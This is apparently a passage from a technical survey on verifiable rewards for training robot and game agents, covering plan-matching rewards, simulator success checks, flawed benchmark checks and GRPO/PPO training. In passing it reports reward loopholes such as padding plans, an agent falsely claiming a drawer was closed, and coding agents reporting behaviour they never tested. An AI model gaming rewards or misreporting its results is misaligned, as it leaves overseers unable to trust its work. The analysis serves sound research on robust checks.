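The gripper's position at each moment of a robot recording is another label that needs no annotator. *Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned these positions into multiple-choice questions. The simulator's own generator produced 50 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks, and a program marked the key moments in each demonstration. A 7-billion-parameter model then had to choose which of four positions the gripper should reach next. Other questions covered where the gripper was now and which way it should move. There were about 7,500 questions in total, and the model earned a reward when its answer exactly matched the correct option, plus the usual format reward.

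Multiple-choice answers are very easy to check, but a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The three wrong positions are random, so the model may be able to rule some out without understanding the task. Kim and colleagues tried having the model write the coordinates itself, with a reward that fell as the distance to the recorded position grew. This worked better than multiple choice when the model only had to predict the next position, but worse once they added questions about the current position. Multiple choice with all three kinds of question gave the best results on movement and spatial reasoning.

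They then tested whether these skills carried over to control, using a simulated benchmark in which the model has to write the robot's actions as numbers. Success rose from 8.92% to 11.68% with reinforcement learning. Two versions trained with SFT on the same demonstrations scored 0, which suggests that SFT had damaged the model's ability to answer in a new format, a problem the paper also attributes to SFT. Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning here may be that it caused less forgetting.

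The gains were uneven. On the team's own benchmark, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 3, the trained model's planning score fell from 1.66 to 1.44, perhaps because the questions were only about the next position. Its movement score was 0.76, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.72, but this was the best of three training runs, which averaged 0.65.

### Comparing plans

A plan is harder to compare with a label because both its steps and their order matter. *RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on a reward that simply counts matching actions favours long, muddled plans. If the reference plan is to pick up an apple and put it on the table, the model can raise its score by writing more actions, because some of them are likely to match.

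Stricter rules have other problems. If the rule compares steps by position, one unnecessary step at the start causes all the later ones to be marked wrong. If it counts correct steps only until the first mistake, a plan gets no credit for recovering from an early error.

RoboGPT-R1 instead uses the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of reference steps that appear in the plan in the right order, even if other steps come between them. If this length is $k$ and the reference has $n$ steps, the reward is $k/n$.

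Bo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation*, take a different approach. Their rule pairs the steps of the two plans so that the total similarity $W$ is as high as possible. Two steps score 0.3 for the same action and 0.7 for the same object and location. For a plan of $M$ steps and a reference of $N$ steps, the reward for content is

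$$R = \frac{W}{\max(M,N)} - 0.1\,|M-N|.$$

For example, the reference plan for making tea has four steps: open the cup, pour from the teapot into a jug, pour from the jug into the cup, and put the lid on.

| Plan | Common subsequence | Pairing with length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The four steps in order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The four steps in reverse | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The four steps in order, plus four irrelevant ones | 1.00 | 0.10 |
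| Only the first two steps | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The common-subsequence reward penalises wrong order but not padding, because it divides by the length of the reference plan. A model could repeat the full list of permitted actions $n$ times, and its output would contain any $n$-step reference plan in the right order and earn the full $k/n$ reward. The format reward would not catch this, since it tests only whether the output has the required fields and the actions exist. RoboGPT-R1's reward therefore leaves open the loophole that its paper warns about. The pairing rule closes this loophole but ignores order, even though Bo and colleagues call their matching "ordered". Ignoring order is harmless when a robot puts fruit into a basket but not when it makes tea. Dividing the length of the common subsequence by the length of the longer plan would penalise both padding and wrong order.

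In practice, Liu and colleagues got good results from the common subsequence. They measured success by executing the plans in a simulated household, so padding alone would have helped little. SFT on plans written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had already raised the model's success rate from 1.33% to 42%. Reinforcement learning with the common subsequence raised it to 55.33% overall, and from 26% to 50% on long tasks. Step-by-step matching reached only 43.67% overall and lowered the rate on long tasks to 20%. The gain was smaller in a different simulated environment, where the trained model succeeded 22% of the time, up from 14.67% before training. A 72-billion-parameter model of the same family, without this training, succeeded 50.33% of the time there.

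Bo and colleagues obtained reference plans with little effort by joining recordings of short skills into longer tasks, so they knew the correct sequence from the start. Their specialised model scored 76% when it had to write complete plans, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this test used the same pairing measure as the training, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to zero because it did not write its steps in the required form. In a multiple-choice version, both general models did better than the specialised one. Much of the gap in the full-plan test therefore probably comes from the specialised model's practice with the format.

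The planner was still useful on a real robot arm. Across ten household instructions, the full system completed between 50% and 100% of attempts, while the same controller without the planner never exceeded 40%. In the largest share of the failures, 43.6%, the model wrote a correct plan but the controller could not carry it out, which a check on the plan cannot detect.

### Right answers and unverified reasons

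Comparing an answer with a label doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Song and colleagues' model was asked to find the part of a door that opens it. It reasoned that the gripper should approach the keyhole, and it boxed the lock instead of the doorknob. The mistake was detectable because the box was wrong. If the label had also covered the lock, the same reasoning would have earned a high reward.

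Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, examined this problem in driving. Their model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, answers multiple-choice questions about a traffic scene from eight camera images. The reward is 2 for the correct option, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if the verifier finds no answer, with small adjustments for format. The verifier checks only the chosen letter and the form of the output, not which images, if any, support the answer.

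Training raised accuracy on 5,519 test questions from 73.78% to 75.43%. The model corrected 215 wrong answers but missed 124 questions it had previously answered correctly. In 213 of the 215 corrections, the earlier answer had been readable but wrong, so almost all the corrections came from choosing a different answer rather than fixing the format.

The model may have improved by learning which kinds of option tend to be correct, rather than by using the images better. The test software could also replace a missing camera image with a black one without recording the change, so some correct answers may not have depended on that camera. The test prompt asked for the answer alone, so the model wrote out no reasoning to inspect. Researchers could check what the answers depend on by blanking out or swapping individual images to see whether the answers change, or by asking annotators to mark the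 relevant evidence. Rickesh and colleagues did neither, and they do not claim that the model sees the scene better. They also did not compare the model with an SFT model trained on the same data, so the gain may not be specific to reinforcement learning.

Changes in accuracy also varied by type of question, which the average doesn't show. Accuracy on routine perception and prediction rose by 5.93 percentage points, while accuracy on predicting hazards in safety-critical scenes fell by 1.82 points, from 542 to 530 correct answers out of 659. That drop of 12 questions is small and could be due to chance. But the reward weighted every question equally, so gains on easy questions could offset losses on safety-critical ones. Rickesh and colleagues propose weighting safety-critical questions more heavily.

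## Checks that read the state of a simulator

A simulator can show what would have happened if the robot had acted on its answer, which a label cannot. To compute motion, the simulator has to keep an exact record of where every object is, how far every joint has moved and how hard touching surfaces press on each other. A success test compares some of these numbers with limits that the test's author chose, so it needs no stored answer.

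The simulator's record can also show when an agent is wrong about its own result. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled simulated robots by writing programs. One model, told to close a drawer, reported after 25 rounds of programming that the drawer was fully closed, but the simulator's record showed that it was still open.

### Building a check for the drawer

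LIBERO's file for the running example only has to require that the cabinet's middle region is `Open`. Some code must then define what counts as open. The version below is hypothetical, with invented numbers, but any such code involves similar decisions.

The drawer slides on one joint, and the simulator stores how far the drawer is open as $q$, which ranges from 0 when it is shut to 16 cm when it reaches the stop. The check could turn this distance into a yes or no by requiring $q \ge 12$ cm, which would let a person reach inside.

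The next decision is how long the drawer must stay open. Because LIBERO ends a rollout at the first success, a drawer that flies open and rolls shut would pass. Requiring the drawer to stay open past the threshold for 20 steps in a row, which is one second if the robot receives 20 commands a second, prevents this.

The instruction also names one drawer out of three. An arm that catches two handles at once has not quite done what it was told, so the check can require the other drawers to stay within 1 cm of where they started. Comparing them with their starting positions, and not with zero, allows for scenes in which another drawer is already open. In centimetres, the full rule returns 1 if

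$$q_{\text{mid}}(t) \ge 12,\qquad |q_{\text{top}}(t)-q_{\text{top}}(0)| \le 1,\qquad |q_{\text{bottom}}(t)-q_{\text{bottom}}(0)| \le 1$$

for 20 consecutive steps $t$, and 0 otherwise. It does not require the robot to let go of the handle, because the instruction doesn't ask for that.

A badly chosen threshold is enough to make this check give wrong results. With a threshold of 1 cm, a rollout in which the gripper drags the drawer 3 cm and slips off the handle counts as a success. This false positive rewards the policy for stopping early. With a threshold of 15.9 cm, a drawer pulled out 14 cm counts as a failure, so the policy gets no reward even though most people would call the drawer open.

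The thresholds in these checks can be finer than a camera shows. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a robot put a lid on a container 6 mm off-centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees. The attempt failed because the limits were 2 mm and 4 degrees, but in the camera view it looked almost the same as a successful one. A person who had asked the robot to put the lid on might have accepted either attempt.

### Published checks that disagree with their instructions

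Established benchmarks contain both kinds of error. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found mismatches between instruction and check in all four robot benchmarks they examined. In RoboTwin 2.0, a bottle-shaking task counts as done once the robot lifts the bottle. A button-pressing task in RoboDojo requires exactly two presses of the blue button between two groups of red presses, but this rule is missing from the instruction. In one LIBERO task, the instruction is to put a bowl on the front bowl, but the check requires it to be on the back one.

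The researchers went through every RoboDojo task and found 20 with such problems. They rewrote the checks to match the instructions and judged the same recorded attempts again. One coding agent had practised 16 of these tasks, with success or failure as its only feedback. It scored 27.8% over 320 test attempts under the original checks and 47.2% under the rewritten ones. The researchers relied on their own reading of the instructions to write the new checks, but they inspected every changed verdict by hand and found no mistakes.

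Huang and colleagues explain that these mismatches went unnoticed because the benchmarks were designed for policies that copy demonstrations, which already include the unstated details. An agent that learns from outcomes has to discover those details by chance, and on the button task this agent never did. A check that was good enough for comparing imitation policies may therefore need fixing before it can be used as a reward.

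### Goals written in logic

Many benchmarks, including LIBERO, write their goals in a version of the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL). A BDDL file lists the objects in a scene, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. A simplified file for the drawer might contain:

```
(:init (and (not (open middle_drawer)) (not (open top_drawer))))
(:goal (and (open middle_drawer) (not (open top_drawer))))
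```

Longer tasks can break down into several such pairs. *Scene2Demo* (2026) divides putting a glass in a refrigerator into four: the refrigerator goes from closed to open, the glass leaves the table, the glass moves from the gripper into the refrigerator, and the refrigerator goes from open to closed. The logic is easy to read and reuse, but it still depends on thresholds in the code that defines `open`, and a badly chosen threshold affects every task that uses that definition.

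A program can also check a plan against a BDDL file without simulating any physics. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write household plans as sequences of actions, which a separate controller would have to carry out. Their checking program starts with the facts in the file. For each action, it looks up which facts must already hold and which facts the action changes. For example, a plan must open a closed gift basket before putting a candle in it. If the plan skips this step, the program records an error but continues, and it may still list the candle as inside the basket.

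At the end, the program knows the share $G$ of goal facts that hold, whether all of them do ($C$ = 1 or 0), and whether any action broke a rule ($E$ = 1 or 0). The main reward is

$$R = -0.5 + 2.5\,G - E + 0.5\,C.$$

A complete plan without errors earns 2.5. A plan that reaches the goal through an illegal step earns 1.5, as does a legal plan that achieves four of five goal facts. Each check takes milliseconds and always gives the same result for the same plan. It needs no reference plan, so it accepts any workable order of steps, unlike RoboGPT-R1, which compares the plan with a reference sequence. Harmless extra actions don't lower this score, but a separate bonus favours short responses once the plans are reliably correct.

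Shi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 97 unseen tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, with a one-armed and a two-armed robot for each. Its share of complete, error-free plans rose as follows:

| Stage | 97 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K | Separate set of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3% | 72.0% |
| After SFT | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 94.3% |
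| With the bonus for short responses | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Best larger model, without this training | 93.8% | 97.5% |

Most of the gain came from SFT, which also used the checker. A larger model wrote several plans for each task, and the researchers kept the shortest one that passed. The bonus cut the average response on the 97 tasks from 999 to 207 tokens with no loss of accuracy. The lead over the best larger model on these tasks is about seven plans out of 194, and it may be somewhat inflated because the team also used the tasks to monitor training. The result applies only to planning, since every legal action succeeds in the program and making coffee can be a single step.

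A logical goal can also be wrong, even when its file runs without errors. In one BEHAVIOR-1K task, the instruction is to place three Easter eggs next to a single tree, but the official goal puts one of them next to a shrub. Shi and colleagues also generated BDDL files from 50 task videos. Their program loaded all 50, but a language model that reviewed the objects, starting facts and goals accepted only 37.

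### Testing a check before training

The least a check should do is return 0 at the starting state and 1 for a known solution. These two tests catch tasks that are already solved at the start and goals that nothing can satisfy. They do not catch a badly placed threshold, as the three versions of the drawer check show:

| Test rollout | Correct result | 12 cm | 1 cm | 15.9 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
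| The robot does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A saved solution pulls the drawer out fully | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot opens the top drawer instead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The drawer flies open and shuts within half a second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The gripper drags the drawer 3 cm and slips off | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| A finger hooks the drawer's edge and pulls it out 14 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Testers have to think of plausible near misses that a loose check would accept and valid solutions, different from their own, that a strict check would reject, because only these cases expose the errors.

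Liu and colleagues give similar instructions to a coding agent that reviews their checks. The agent resets the scene and replays the saved solution, then tries cases such as taking no action, using the wrong object, succeeding only briefly and completing the task in a different but legitimate way. It also checks that every condition in the code matches a requirement in the task instruction, and that the code measures every result the instruction requires. This comparison would have exposed RoboDojo's hidden button rule.

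For some test cases, the reviewer edits the positions stored in a recording without running the robot. These cases show how the code responds to the edited positions, but not whether a robot could produce them. The instructions also forbid the reviewer from calling a check "hack-proof", which is sensible because a policy may find failures that no tester imagined.

### SIMA 2: tasks that people propose and complete

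In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used verifiable rewards to train an agent for three-dimensional video games. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model that sees the screen and controls the game through a keyboard and mouse. The team first trained it on recordings of human play and a smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, a written instruction and a verification function.

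Most of the tasks came from contractors, whom the team placed in random game states and asked to explore and suggest several things a player could do from there. To get more tasks, the team ran its verification functions over recordings of human play, found the moments when a player reached a goal, and paired each moment with a nearby game state. It then kept only tasks that a person could complete within a time limit. Other tasks paired random screenshots with questions and answers that people had suggested. The agent earned a reward for completing a task or answering correctly, and some tasks gave extra rewards for following instructions closely.

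Human completion, like the saved solution for the drawer, shows that the task is possible from that starting state. It doesn't show that the function rejects failures. Each task also requires some human play, although the agent can then practise the task any number of times.

Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so a program often has to check the screen instead. The SIMA Team read object positions directly in its research environments. In commercial games, it used text recognition to detect messages and menus, and rules about pixel colours and the agent's key presses. When neither method would work, five human raters watched each video. Where possible, the team required a message to stay on screen for several seconds. Some tasks also limited how much the agent could do after finishing, to test whether it had recognised that it was done.

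SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in the games used for training and came close to experienced human players. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. In ASKA and Minecraft, which were not used for training, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1.

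These comparisons cover the whole training process, so they do not show how much the verifiable rewards contributed. The paper does report results after each of the two stages for tests of general ability. Relative to the original Gemini model, the mathematics score was 25.5% lower after supervised training and 15.4% lower after reinforcement learning. For programming, the loss grew from 4.0% to 8.4%. The SIMA Team calls the decline minor, but the drop in mathematics seems too large for that description.

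A later experiment used Gemini models in place of both the human proposals and the verification functions. One model set tasks while SIMA 2 played ASKA, and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players.

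This training uses a learned reward model rather than a verifier, because Gemini estimates success from video. Gemini also produced the final scores, so they may partly measure how well the agent learned to earn its high ratings. Progress in the game is better evidence. When Gemini also chose the practice tasks, the resulting agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 under human instruction, and built a shelter within an hour.

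### Producing environments in bulk

Coding agents can now write the starting scene, the instruction and the check together. RoboUniverse-10K contains 10,807 simulated environments made this way, with 10,307 for training and 500 for testing. By comparison, LIBERO, which was built by hand, has 130 tasks.

Each environment begins with a video of a real robot. The largest source for one-armed tasks is DROID, which supplied 2,591 of them. A coding agent watches the video, writes an instruction, and rebuilds the scene in a simulator using tools that outline objects and estimate depth. It then writes a program that solves the task and a verifier that recognises success. The solution must move objects through contact and friction, so the agent may not attach an object to the gripper or overwrite the object's position during the task.

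The verifier is hidden from the model that later attempts the task. It runs after the attempt ends, reads the final state and the log, and returns 1 only if every condition holds. If the task is to take a keychain out of a bag, the conditions might be that the lid is open, the keychain is outside the bag and the grippers have let go.

A separate agent audited every environment and either repaired faults or sent the environment back. Ten human experts then checked the test tasks by comparing each one with its source video and reading the verifier's code. Only agents checked the 10,307 training environments. Liu and colleagues do not report how many candidate test tasks the experts sent back, which would give some idea of the error rate in the training set. If 2% of the training checks were wrong, about 200 environments would reward the wrong outcome.

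In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build 25 simulations of physical work, such as welding and pouring wine, with 200 tasks. Left to themselves, the agents sometimes replaced missing physics with an animation or reported behaviour they had never tested. Checking images was not enough, because an image could show an object that had no physical effect on anything. Four auditing agents therefore reviewed each simulation over three rounds, rerunning its experiments and trying to break it with permitted robot actions. Six more agents checked each task. All the auditors ran on Claude Opus 5.5, the same model as the coding agents, so they may have shared some of the same blind spots.

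The checks can be elaborate. For one welding task, the program checks the solidified metal against an American welding standard, testing whether the weld is continuous, fused, large enough and sufficiently free of pores. A failed weld earns partial reward in proportion to how much of it is sound.

Liu and colleagues require a program that completes each task, which proves that the task is solvable but excludes anything the agent that builds the tasks cannot do. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks beyond current models, so they required evidence that each necessary interaction was possible, with artificial forces helping the robot if needed, but not a complete solution. The best models failed every test task, with an average reward of 0.06. Some of those tasks may be faulty rather than just hard, and it is difficult to tell which without a complete solution.

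RoboUniverse-10K separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 85.8% of the test tasks, while four open models solved between 2.6% and 10.0%. Liu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train an open model on about 17,000 recorded attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which raised the open model's success rate from 0.8% to 21.2%. They describe the environments as ready for reinforcement learning but have not yet reported a run, so the automatic checks remain untested as rewards at this scale.

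### What a simulator cannot verify

The simulator's record is exact only for the simulated world. When the drawer check returns 1, a simulated joint has moved 12 cm under forces the program computed, but the real drawer may be stiffer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that video alone rarely shows the resistance of a latch or the friction in a hinge, and that their environments do not model well actions such as opening a microwave door.

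Simplifications elsewhere in the scene also affect the check. The agents that build the scenes may treat fixed furniture as immovable. If an agent does this to a light cabinet, a policy can pull with any force in simulation and still pass, while the same pull in a real kitchen might drag the whole cabinet across the table. The check would need to limit force as well as distance, which works only if the simulator's contact forces are realistic.

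Real-world measurements can narrow this gap one property at a time. For example, the bottle in Aggarwal and Welleck's wine-pouring simulation empties at a rate that researchers had measured on a real bottle. That measurement is good evidence about how the wine flows, but not about how the bottle slips in a gripper. To find out how much force it takes to open a particular drawer, someone would have to measure it or let the robot try.

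## How a policy learns from success and failure

An outcome reward shows whether a robot opened a drawer but not which of its movements were right. The training algorithm therefore has to compare rollouts that ended differently and make the actions in the successful ones more likely.

### One training step

GRPO makes this comparison within a group of rollouts from the same starting state. Li and colleagues use it on a policy that divides the range of each action number into bins and gives every bin a probability. The policy then picks bins at random according to these probabilities, so several attempts from one starting state will differ. One training step has four parts:

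1. The simulator loads a starting state, such as the closed cabinet, and the policy attempts the task $G$ times.
2. The verifier gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout was than the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and actions from the others become less probable.

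In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) follow this recipe with groups of 8 and 512 rollouts per update, or 64 groups. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the robot opens the drawer in 2 of 8 attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38. The rarer outcome always carries more weight per attempt.

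The update then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_L,\,1+\varepsilon_H)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

- $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th number the policy chose in rollout $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is what it observed at that point.
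- $|a_i|$ is how many numbers the rollout contains. Dividing by it keeps long rollouts from dominating the update.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of that choice divided by its probability when the robot made it. A rise from 10% to 11% gives a ratio of 1.1.
- The clip function holds the ratio within a range, which for Li and colleagues runs from 0.8 to 1.28.
- Taking the minimum removes any benefit from moving past the limit, but still lets training undo a change in the wrong direction.

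If the policy chose a movement with 10% probability and the rollout succeeded, the objective favours raising that probability, but only up to 12.8%. If the rollout failed, the objective favours lowering it, but only down to 8%. These limits exist because the rollouts came from the old policy and become less informative as the new policy moves away from it. The next update uses new rollouts and measures changes from the new probabilities.

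### When every rollout ends the same way

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

Suppose each attempt from a given starting state succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

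$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Dividing $G$ by this chance gives the average number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group. For groups of 8:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a success rate of 1%, 28% of groups of 32 are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. But each group uses four times as many rollouts as a group of 8, so it still takes more than 100 rollouts on average to get a mixed group.

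The formula applies to one starting state, so a success rate averaged over many can mislead. A policy that always opens the drawer from half the starting states and never from the other half has a success rate of 50% but produces no mixed groups. On a task of lifting a pot with two arms, Deng and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO had to discard 70% of its earliest batches of rollouts, and about 20% later in training.

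The first requirement is therefore a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. Li and colleagues tested this on five two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. Without demonstrations of these tasks, their policy scored 0% on all five, both before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised success at picking up two bottles from only 1.2% to 4.3% with 100 demonstrations per task, and from 29.7% to 68.3% with 1,000.

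Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds little when the starting success rate is below 5%. This threshold probably depends on the task and the training budget, since *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports high final success on tasks that started as low as 3%. Results can also differ widely among tasks with similar starting rates. With 100 demonstrations, Li and colleagues' other four tasks started between 7.8% and 10.1% and finished between 18.8% and 51.6%.

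### Getting the first successes

The usual remedy is to train on a few demonstrations first. In *πRL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) needed at least 40 demonstrations, one for each of 40 LIBERO tasks, to get some successes on every task. That was enough for the newer of their two models. For the older one, they used 58 demonstrations for three suites and 208 for the suite of long tasks.

A policy can learn more from the same demonstrations if a curriculum makes the task easier at first. *FlashRFCL* (2026) uses a reverse-forward curriculum for 0-or-1 rewards. The reverse part starts the robot near the end of a demonstration, for example with the gripper already around the handle, and moves the start earlier as the policy improves. The forward part then extends training to other starting states. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time from the normal start but 50% of the time from the handle,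 starting at the handle raises the share of mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, from 8% to 99%. This requires a simulator that can load any saved state, which is impossible on a physical robot.

An existing policy can also guide a new one. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a pretrained VLA suggests actions to a separate agent early in training and then stops. The agent often kept improving after the guidance ended, whereas it often failed to learn from sparse rewards when trained without guidance.

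Once some attempts succeed, the algorithm can make better use of them by discarding uniform groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Li and colleagues discard these groups and keep sampling until every group in the batch is mixed, which raised success on LIBERO's long tasks by about 15%. Resampling keeps each update at full size but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to find a success. The discarded rollouts mostly waste simulator time. *RL-VLA³* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports one setup in which the policy took 9 seconds to produce 640 actions and the simulator took 22 seconds to compute their effects. Discarding uniform groups largely prevented a collapse in one of Zang and colleagues' training runs but made much less difference in two other settings.

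A higher sampling temperature makes a policy try unusual actions more often during practice. Li and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1.6, which would change a 95% to 5% preference between two movements to about 86% to 14%. The higher temperature raised success by about 15%, although the extra randomness can spoil attempts that would otherwise have worked.

Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 added about 10%. The higher limit helps rare but useful actions become more likely. If every update raised an action's probability as far as the limit allows, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 updates under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

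Deng and colleagues use the groups that others discard by adding to the reward a score between 0 and 1 for how cleanly the robot moved, multiplied by 0.2. In the main experiments, this score depends on the largest force the robot applied to any object other than the target. A failure earns at most 0.2 and a success at least 1, so every success still outranks every failure. They also stop dividing by the standard deviation, because that would turn tiny differences among eight failures into full-sized advantages. On four tasks, the method matched the best result of ordinary GRPO with 22% to 56% fewer rollouts. It works only if cleaner movement tends to go with success. In a group of failures, a robot that touches nothing gets the best score, so training still needs some successes to direct the policy towards the task.

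When successes are rare, most of the advantages in an update are negative. *HPO* (2026) reduces the weight of these negative terms so they don't outweigh the few positive ones. This approach may not suit robots that start without training. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried a related change that limits how quickly failed actions lose probability. On a simulated lifting task with sparse rewards and untrained action networks, the policy reached 7% success, compared with 73% under ordinary clipping. Yi and colleagues think the limit kept the policy too close to its random starting behaviour.

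### One result for hundreds of actions

A drawer attempt that runs for the full 320 steps contains 2,240 action numbers, seven for each step, and GRPO gives them all the same advantage. If the gripper reaches the handle correctly and then slips off, training makes the good approach less likely along with the slip. Working out which actions led to success or failure is called the credit assignment problem.

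GRPO uses averages across rollouts to separate useful movements from irrelevant ones. In the example with 2 successes in 8 rollouts, the advantages add up to zero, so the updates to a movement that appears in every rollout roughly cancel. A movement that appears mainly in successes becomes more likely. On long tasks, it takes many rollouts to distinguish the useful differences from the irrelevant ones.

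Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, gives each decision its own advantage. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the future reward $V(s_t)$ from the current state. When a success earns 1 and later rewards count in full, this prediction is the chance of success. After each decision, the algorithm compares the new prediction with the old one:

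$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

Here $R_t$ is now the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the algorithm looks when it judges an action. In a hypothetical failed attempt with $\gamma = 1$, the critic's predictions might change as follows:

| Event | Prediction before | Prediction after | $\delta$ |
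|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper reaches the handle | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| The gripper slips off | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Time runs out | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, reaching the handle gets +0.3 even though the attempt failed. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets −0.5, the sum of all three changes, which includes the drop from the later slip. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ balance the critic's errors against the noise in the final outcome.

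Zang and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on 25 pick-and-place tasks in the ManiSkill simulator. OpenVLA, an open model, reached 96.1% success with PPO and 84.4% with GRPO. A variant that outputs several actions at once reached 97.7% with PPO and 94.1% with GRPO, but the gap widened in unfamiliar conditions, where it reached 77.1% and 60.6%. PPO was also more stable. To save memory, the team built PPO's critic as a small addition to the policy network. The critic worked better when it predicted a value for each action than for each chunk of several actions. GRPO, which has no critic, was enough for 98% success across LIBERO's 130 tasks, so a critic may matter less on some tasks than on others.

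Action chunks can make credit assignment harder with PPO too. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues' policy succeeded 70.3% of the time during practice when it executed 20 actions per observation, and 56.0% of the time when it executed 5. After 100 training steps, it did better with 5 actions, succeeding 93.5% of the time compared with 87.5% for 20.

A critic needs no labels beyond the outcome. *π*0.6* (2025) trains one from a single success label per episode, with a reward of −1 for each step and a large penalty for failure. The critic learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that cuts the prediction from 100 steps to 90 was clearly useful, even if the episode is far from over.

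### Success Visitation Matching

Process rewards can also help with credit assignment, but hand-written ones need a new formula for each task. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, build one automatically from outcome rewards. They sort past episodes into successes and failures, then train a network called a discriminator to estimate which set a given state and action came from. The new reward is

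$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{f(s,a)}{1-f(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is the original 0-or-1 reward, and $f$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the state and action came from a success. The clip function keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$, which here has a different role from the one in PPO, sets the weight of the extra term. With hypothetical values of $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, three movements towards the drawers might score as follows:

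| Movement | $f$ | Logarithm | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the middle handle | 0.9 | 2.2, clipped to 2 | +0.20 |
| Upwards, equally common in both sets | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the top handle | 0.2 | −1.39 | −0.14 |

The policy now gets feedback at every step. As it practises, new episodes join the two sets and the discriminator trains on them. If the policy finds a way to collect the extra reward without finishing the task, those attempts join the set of failures, and the discriminator should gradually score them lower.

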